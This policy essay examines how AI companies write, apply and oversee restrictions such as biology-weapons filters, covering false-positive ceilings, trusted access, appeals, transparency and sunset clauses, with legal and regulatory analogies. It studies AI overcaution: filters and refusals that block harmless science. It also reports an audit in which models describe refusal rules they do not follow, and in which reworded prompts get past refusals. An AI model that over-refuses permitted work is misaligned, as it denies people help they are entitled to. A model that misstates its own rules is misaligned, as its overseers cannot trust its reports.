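A rule that describes only forbidden requests doesn't give staff and classifiers a clear boundary between what is forbidden and what is allowed. Anthropic described harmless uses in detail when it rewrote the Fable 5 rules in August 2026, and fallbacks fell sharply. On another help page, Anthropic tells programmers that they don't need special access to review code, fix known problems or sort security alerts.

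These examples name tasks, whereas Google's policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that the policy was not clear enough about how the company would apply these exceptions. Anyone can claim a purpose, for example by saying they are a student. But "explain how influenza spreads between mammals" is the same request whoever makes it, and the company can decide in advance that the answer is safe.

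Listing permitted cases in a rule can cause two problems. Attackers can imitate the cases, as the grant proposal suggests, and cautious staff may treat the list as complete and block any harmless request that isn't on it. The rule can prevent the second problem by stating that the model should answer anything the rule doesn't forbid.

### A ceiling on false positives

Companies usually set a target for how many dangerous requests a filter should catch. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold it must reach. Its instructions for choosing safeguards don't limit how many harmless requests may be blocked, although OpenAI's safety advisers are supposed to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If a filter is scored only on the dangerous requests it catches, the easiest way to improve its score is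 to block more requests.

A ceiling on false positives gives staff a reason to object when a restriction exceeds it. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85%, but that improvement is hard to judge because the company hasn't said how many would be acceptable. China allows a model to refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer, which at least gives a fixed point for comparison.

A single ceiling on the share of harmless questions a filter may block can hide heavy blocking of one group. Suppose people send 980,000 everyday biology questions and 20,000 questions from virologists, all harmless. If the filter blocks 0.1% of the everyday questions and 40% of the virologists', it blocks 980 + 8,000 = 8,980 questions, or about 0.9% of the total. It meets a 1% ceiling even though virologists lose two-fifths of their questions. Separate ceilings for coursework, health questions, clinical work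 and research would reveal the problem.

The company also needs to send about 300 independent harmless questions, with none blocked, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With the 144 always-answer prompts in the BioTIER test, it could confirm only that the rate is below about 2%, even if none were blocked. A company could make its results look better by choosing easy questions, so outsiders should write some of them.

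A rigid ceiling could be dangerous if a new model turned out to be far more capable than expected. With such a ceiling, Anthropic would have had to delay Fable 5 or release it with a filter the company didn't trust. A better rule would let the company exceed the ceiling if it published the reason, the expected number of blocked requests and the work needed to get back below the ceiling.

### The mildest response that works

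The necessity requirement also applies to how a model responds. Companies often have several options besides a full answer:

| Response | Where it works best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer with a warning | The main danger is to the user | It doesn't stop someone who intends harm |
| Partial answer | The general explanation is safe but the steps are not | The user may not notice what is missing |
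| Fallback to a weaker model | The danger comes from the strongest model's extra ability | The company may use it too freely because the user still gets an answer |
| Refusal | Any useful answer would give dangerous help | Users with a good reason get nothing |

A company can keep refusals rare by offering several kinds of response. If only one is available, the company will tend to use it for very different cases. The man poisoned by sodium bromide needed a warning, while someone who asks how to make H5N1 more contagious should get at most a general explanation of why scientists worry about such experiments. The company should also tell the user which response it chose.

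Human-rights bodies grade hateful speech in a similar way. The UN-backed Rabat Plan of Action separates criminal speech, speech that may justify civil or administrative penalties, and intolerant speech that should bring no legal penalty. Its test for criminal speech has six parts: the context, the speaker, the intent, the content, the size of the audience and the likelihood of harm. A chatbot company usually knows the content of a request but little about the other five, which is a reason to be cautious about refusing on content alone.

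The public-policy consultant Caroline De Cock argues in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* that private conversations with chatbots deserve looser rules than public posts, because people use chatbots to explore ideas, much as they would use a notebook. A chatbot could also add context or other views instead of refusing. Her argument works well for questions and early drafts but is less convincing for a thousand finished posts by invented customers, which a user can publish in minutes.

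### Trusted access

Some requests are too risky to answer for everyone but important to scientists. Trusted access lets a company keep the public rule strict for them without stopping legitimate research. In August 2026, Anthropic was setting up such a program for biology with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

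Anthropic's cybersecurity rules show how to limit exceptions for verified users. They separate activities that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware, from those that defenders also need, such as testing whether attackers can exploit a flaw. Verified users can apply to do the second kind of work but not the first. This prevents each exception from becoming a precedent for a more dangerous one.

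David Sacks's objection that AI companies would create haves and have-nots is partly right. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, but only selected institutions can join its access program. A scientist at a large drug company therefore has a much better chance of getting access than one working alone or at a small university in a poor country. The US government's role in Anthropic's program could also make foreign scientists wonder whether they will get equal treatment.

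Giving nobody access would be more equal than giving it to only some people, but it would delay vaccines and treatments for everyone. Laboratories already have unequal access, since a student can read about anthrax but can't order a sample. Unequal access is therefore easier to defend for a small set of hazardous methods than for ordinary biology, which a company should make available to everyone.

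Companies can also make verification easier. Anthropic's cybersecurity program has three levels of access, and people with ordinary paid subscriptions can apply for one of them. For a separate research plan, Anthropic verifies the head of a university or nonprofit laboratory, who can then add the lab's other researchers. A similar system for biology would give students and junior scientists access without a contract of their own.

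Trusted access reduces a company's incentive to fix its public filter. Paying laboratories were one reason for Anthropic to narrow its biology filter, but that reason weakens once they have their own version. Setting a separate limit on false positives for each version would preserve some of that incentive.

Verification also can't show that a project is harmless. The users Anthropic found hiding their purpose had reached Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. A company therefore still has to monitor verified users, which some scientists may find intrusive.

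### Removing knowledge from training data

Filters and refusals offer little protection once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because users can remove the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether removing dangerous knowledge from the training data would make a model harder to retrain this way. O'Brien and colleagues trained the resulting models on up to 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats to try to restore that knowledge. These models resisted the retraining far better than models with other safeguards.

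Goldman (2025) reports in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that the filtering didn't noticeably reduce overall performance. This suggests that a developer can remove one area of knowledge without making the model worse at law, programming or history. The model may still be less useful to virologists, since the filter removed some knowledge of their field.

The method leaves the model able to use facts that a user supplies, and it is also hard to adjust. A developer who removes too much can't fix the mistake by changing a threshold, and may have to retrain the model. Trusted scientists also need a separate version of the model.

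Users may not notice that anything is missing, because a filtered model may give a confident wrong answer where another model would refuse. Outsiders can rarely inspect the filter. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, who worked on the study, told Goldman that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. OpenAI has disclosed that it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material when it trained a later model for public download. Reuse makes sense, but it can carry an overly broad filter from one model to the next.

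Filtering therefore suits a small body of technical knowledge that very few people need. It would work badly for false health claims, because a model trained without any mention of the claim that vaccines cause autism would have trouble explaining to a worried parent why the claim is wrong.

### A vague rule rewritten

Suppose a company has the rule "The model must not discuss dangerous biology." The rule doesn't explain what makes biology dangerous, so it could cover anthrax, hay fever or a school lesson on cells. A bounded version might read:

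| Part of the rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Harm | The deliberate release of a germ or toxin that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |
| Forbidden help | Detailed instructions, designs or troubleshooting for obtaining such an agent illegally, making it more contagious, more deadly or harder to treat, producing it for release, or releasing it |
| Comparison | The rule applies only if the answer, alone or with earlier answers, would help a user substantially more than public sources do |
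| Open to everyone | How diseases spread and evolve, how vaccines and drugs work, symptoms and treatment, laboratory safety, the history of biological weapons, and anything else the rule does not forbid |
| Open to verified scientists | Detailed methods for approved research, including some that the public rule forbids, but never help with illegal acquisition or release |
| Response | A general explanation without the dangerous details, or a refusal if even that would give substantial help; the user always gets a notice |
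| False positives | No more than 1% of harmless requests in each of four groups: coursework, personal health, clinical work and research |
| Additions | A new kind of forbidden help requires published evidence that it meets the five criteria |

The company would also need to add a review date and a way to appeal. The figure of 50 people comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, and a company could choose another.

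Under this rule, a farmer who asks how H5N1 spreads between mammals and a student who asks about mitochondria both get full answers. A novelist can learn how a fictional investigator might trace an outbreak, but not how to start one. A vaccine laboratory that needs help growing a dangerous virus has to verify its project first. A question about a weak bank falls outside the rule, and the company can't extend the rule to cover it by deciding that financial panic is also "dangerous".

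The hardest cases will involve the word "substantially". Suppose a student asks why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing. One reviewer might think the answer is in any textbook, while another thinks it would save an attacker months of work. The company could safely test which reviewer is right by giving novices a similar problem with a harmless virus. If those who use the model solve it no more often than those who have only a search engine and a textbook, the model should answer the student.

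## Who can check a restriction and undo it?

A company can write a narrow rule and still apply it broadly. To discover and correct this, outsiders need notice when an answer is restricted, a record of how often each rule applies, a way to appeal, independent testing, and a deadline for the company to justify the rule again. Other fields have tried all of these checks, with mixed results.

### Notice

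A user who doesn't know that a company restricted an answer can't complain about it. This was the problem with Anthropic's hidden limit on frontier AI work. In July 2026, the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has blocked or influenced an answer. The Board said the notice should name the country and the restriction.

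Social media offers a precedent. Meta's Oversight Board had told the company to explain to users why it removed their posts, including whether a government had asked for the removal. Meta did so in 2024 and published evidence that the notices reached users. A company with billions of users can therefore send specific notices, though nobody has shown that the notices led Meta to correct more mistakes.

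Models already explain many of their refusals, but the Board warns that these explanations are unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro refused a request from Australia on the grounds that it couldn't write criticism that broke Thailand's laws against insulting the king. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can describe a policy that the developer never wrote. A user who believes it may blame the wrong law or give up.

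In April 2026, an audit tested whether models follow the rules they describe. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models how they would handle requests in 45 harmful categories. Then, in fresh conversations, Mittal sent them test prompts and compared their behavior with their answers:

| Model | Categories where it claimed always to refuse | Average match between stated rule and behavior |
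|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 25% |

Llama had the most absolute rules in its descriptions of its own behavior, but it refused only 56% of the original harmful prompts and 19% of the reworded versions. OpenAI's o4-mini followed its described rules most closely, but its descriptions contained no rule clear enough to test for 13 categories. The type of rule was the same in all four models' descriptions for only five categories, or 11%.

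These scores may exaggerate the mismatch. Software searched the answers for 48 set phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any substantial answer without one as compliance, so it could have missed refusals phrased differently. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, classified the rules that all four stated, although the paper describes this judge as external to them. Still, such errors would have to be very common to explain the large gap between Llama's claims and its behavior.

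A consistent model can also be too strict. Mittal describes one set of prompts as alarming but benign, and every valid response o4-mini gave to them was a refusal. Asking a model about its rules therefore can't establish what it will refuse.

The notice should come from the system that applied the restriction. When a classifier blocks a request, the company can record the rule it used and show the user a fixed message, such as "Our biological weapons filter blocked this answer. No government requested the block." If the model refused because of its training, the company may have no such record. It should then label the answer as a refusal by the model and link to the written policy, without presenting the model's explanation as fact.

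### A record of how often each rule applies

The European Union has the largest public record of moderation decisions. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that restricts a user's post must give the user a statement of reasons that identifies the restriction, the law or company rule behind it, and any use of automation. The platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database that opened in September 2023.

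Eight large social media platforms filed about 353 million statements about their moderation decisions in the database's first 100 days. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared these with the platforms' own reports and found many inconsistencies, especially in X's entries. The database also leaves out the posts, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether a removal was correct. Companies can report decisions on a huge scale, but someone has to check what they report.

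An AI company could publish monthly totals for each rule instead of a statement for every refusal. The totals would show how many requests it checked, how many it blocked and how many blocks were mistakes. The company should also run a fixed set of harmless test questions through the filter. Suppose the share of biology requests that the filter blocks rises from 1% to 3%. If it still blocks 1% of the test questions, users have probably started asking different things. If it now blocks 3% of those too, the filter has become stricter.

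Companies should report government requests separately. The Oversight Board wants them to disclose how they respond to these requests during training, during pre-release testing and after release. They should also publish a policy for handling demands that violate human-rights law, such as those that fail the three-part test. Disclosure about training is especially important because when a company removes material from the training data at a government's request, there are no blocked answers to count.

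The Board had also asked Meta to count government requests based on national law separately from those based on Meta's own rules. An official who has no legal power to remove a post can still report it as a violation of company policy. Without separate totals, the resulting removal looks like ordinary moderation. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests, so AI companies have examples to follow.

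### Appeal

American film censorship shows why it matters who has to start an appeal. Under Maryland law, nobody could show a film until a state board had approved it. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theater owner, tested the law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but a court still convicted him.

The law set no deadline for the board's decision. If the board rejected a film, the theater owner had to go to court and prove that the film deserved protection. In the only reported case that gave timings, the first ruling took four months and the final one on appeal took six.

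In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices reversed the conviction. They allowed states to require advance approval of films, but only with these safeguards:

- The censor has the burden of proving that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must approve the film or go to court, and any ban before the ruling must be brief.
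- A court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. But the Court cited only three cases, and theater owners probably appealed when they expected to win, so the reversals don't show how often the board was wrong. The Court's argument about incentives was stronger. A theater owner might not think one film was worth a long lawsuit, and the film's distributor could show it in other states instead.

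All but one of the states that still censored films stopped within two years of the ruling, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*. The ruling wasn't the only cause, because censors had been losing court cases since 1952 and few states still had active boards. The U.S. Supreme Court later rejected Chicago's procedure because it didn't guarantee a prompt decision. Maryland rewrote its law to include the safeguards and kept censoring films until 1981, when legislators decided the three-person board was no longer worth $100,000, according to Maryland 400's *Maryland Board of Censors goes out of business*.

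A chatbot user has even less reason to challenge a restriction than a theater owner does. Hardly anyone would spend an hour appealing a blocked question about antibiotics, so an appeal should take one click. The company should have to show that the rule covers the request and decide the appeal by a fixed deadline. If it misses the deadline, it could release answers in clearly safe categories such as coursework. It shouldn't automatically release a possible weapons protocol, but it could send that case to an outside reviewer.

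Appeals alone would miss most mistakes, because many users never appeal. The company should also review a random sample of all blocked requests, whether or not users appealed. If reviewers find that 600 out of 1,000 were harmless, the share of harmless requests among all those blocked is probably between 57% and 63%. The company can then correct the filter for everyone instead of reversing one block at a time.

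### Independent testing

Outsiders can check some claims without a company's permission. Dai and colleagues published the code and texts for AI Watchman, their system for monitoring refusals, so others can repeat the tests. Their results also appear on a public website.

Repeated testing has improved other technologies, but testers often can't make a company fix the problems they expose. Dai and colleagues cite the Gender Shades project, which tested facial recognition systems several times and helped companies reduce their higher error rates on darker skin, though it didn't eliminate the problem. Publicity was less effective with Facebook's housing advertisements, where investigations kept finding violations of anti-discrimination law.

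Testing a weapons filter from outside the company is harder. Someone who sends hundreds of suspicious prompts may lose their account. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra stricter for users it considers high risk, so a tester might measure a stricter version than ordinary users get. An approved tester needs an account that behaves like a normal one, permission to send dangerous prompts, and the right to publish the results without the company's approval.

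### A date for justifying the rule again

The United States has a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to use. The list restricts possession, not discussion, but it faces a similar conflict between security and research. A 2002 law requires officials to review and republish it every two years. The reviews have both removed and added entries:

| Review completed | Removed or excluded | Added | Other changes |
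|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 13 | 3 | 11 placed in a new top tier with stricter security |
| January 2017 | None | None | None |
| December 2024 | 5 | None | Nipah virus moved to the top tier |

The first row comes from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), which added the SARS coronavirus, among other agents, to the select agent list. All ten people who commented on the original proposal to list the virus objected, arguing that the cost and paperwork would keep experts from doing important research. The agency listed it anyway, noting that at least 13 infections had been linked to laboratories.

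Regular reviews don't guarantee a shorter list. In 2017, the health department removed nothing from its own list of select agents and toxins, although officials had proposed removals a year earlier, according to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2020).

The 2024 removals were three species of *Brucella* bacteria, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, a disease that affects cattle, bison and other animals, and sometimes people. The Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS, explains the decision in its *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024). The service received 44 comments in favor of removing all three *Brucella* species, 11 in favor of removing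 one, and two against removing one or more. Supporters said that the bacteria were unlikely weapons and that the rules were holding back research on vaccines for wildlife. The service agreed, and noted that antibiotics can treat the disease in people.

In 2018 Congress told the Agriculture Department to consider whether listing a pathogen would seriously hinder research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the pathogen off the list. A review of an AI restriction should also consider harm to research, because reviewers who look only at possible attacks have little reason to lift a restriction.

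In the last review, officials asked for comments in March 2020, proposed the removals in January 2024 and put them into effect in January 2025, almost five years after the request for comments. They described the review as having begun within two years of the previous one, a much easier standard to meet than finishing within two years. Because the pathogens stayed on the list during the review, the delay prolonged the restriction.

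A *sunset clause* reverses this default by ending a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has such a clause, is a good test of how well this works. It lets American intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans, which federal agents can search without a warrant.

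Congress created the Section 702 surveillance power in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines forced lawmakers to debate the power and sometimes to change it. In 2024, for example, they tightened the FBI's rules for searching Americans' messages. A renewal can also expand a power, and the 2024 law widened the range of companies that had to cooperate.

In April 2026, House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal of the surveillance power in Section 702, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Congress extended the power to April 30. It then extended it to June 12, with a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that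 Section 702 was about to expire for the first time after further attempts failed.

The lapse had as much to do with a political appointment as with privacy. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) describes progress toward a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared Pulte would use intelligence against the president's opponents, and refused to renew the power while he was Trump's choice.

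Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but the surveillance continued because the law allows it until a special court's one-year approval ends. The court last approved the program in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Companies that refuse to hand over data still risk fines of $250,000 a day.

In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to put the renewal into the annual defense bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named prominent Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner among those seeking a renewal before the new Congress. The plan was still unsettled by early December.

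Sunset clauses can force a debate, but they don't reliably end a power. For an AI restriction, what the filter does should change on the expiry date, not just the company's permission to use it. Someone should also decide on each renewal separately, using published evidence, so that supporters can't attach the renewal to a measure nobody wants to reject.

An expired rule would be safer returning to its last narrower version than lapsing entirely, since switching off a weapons filter because a committee missed a deadline would be reckless. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with most of biology blocked, for instance, it could have set a date for narrowing the filter unless it published new evidence for keeping it broad. Anthropic would still have needed time to build a narrower filter it trusted, but the deadline would have made any delay visible.

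### What can be public

Publishing everything about a weapons filter would help attackers evade it. But a company that keeps everything secret could extend the filter to ordinary science without anyone being able to prove it. A reasonable division would be:

| Subject | Public | Only for cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The harm, the general kinds of forbidden help, and the permitted uses | Detailed examples and the classifier's training data |
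| Harmless requests | The share blocked among students, patients, clinicians and researchers | Individual blocked requests, without users' names |
| Dangerous requests | The overall share caught in tests | The techniques and wordings that the filter misses |
| Changes | The date, the reason and the kinds of request affected | Test results with hazardous details |
| Government requests | The agency, the legal basis and the company's response | Classified details |

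A restriction's purpose and the categories it covers can safely be public. The American government publishes the names of the pathogens it considers most dangerous, since laboratories couldn't follow the rules on them otherwise. An attacker learns little from reading that a filter covers ways to make a virus more contagious.

A company can publish the share of researchers' harmless questions that it blocks, but a separate rate for every laboratory technique might reveal which techniques it doesn't monitor. It should therefore publish error rates for broad groups of users and give the detailed figures to reviewers.

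The court that oversees Section 702 surveillance shows what reviewers with access to secrets can and can't do. It ruled in 2011 that part of the surveillance was unconstitutional, and in 2018 that the FBI's procedures for searching the collected data were inadequate. Outsiders could hardly have found these problems. But the public didn't learn of either ruling until the following year or later, and the court usually hears only from the government's lawyers.

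Reviewers of an AI filter should hear arguments for and against it. A security specialist could argue for a block, and a virologist with clearance could argue for the scientists it affects. The reviewers could publish their conclusion and the number of requests they examined, without the dangerous details. To keep them independent, the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome conclusion.

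### What American courts can review

The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so a user can't win a lawsuit over Anthropic's biology filter on free speech grounds alone. But a court could consider whether a company broke a contract or misled its customers. Someone who paid for a model that secretly gave worse answers might have such a claim, though a clear notice in the terms of service would weaken it.

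A court can review a law that orders chatbots not to discuss a subject. The company that runs a chatbot could challenge the law, and users might be able to as well, because the Constitution also protects the right to receive information. Some challenges are easier because of *Freedman*, in which the Supreme Court let Freedman challenge the licensing law without first applying for a license, even though the board would have approved his film. A law requiring official approval before a chatbot could answer would raise similar concerns. But courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech.

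Informal government pressure is the hardest kind of restriction to challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. But plaintiffs must link the officials to the harm, and those in *Murthy v. Missouri* couldn't do that well enough to get a court order.

A chatbot user would usually have even less evidence. The same refusal could result from a law, an official's phone call, a company policy or a mistake in training. The disclosures the Oversight Board recommends would help users tell these apart, but a company that gave in to pressure may not want to admit it. If a law required officials to record and publish their requests to AI companies, users and courts could compare those records with the companies' disclosures.
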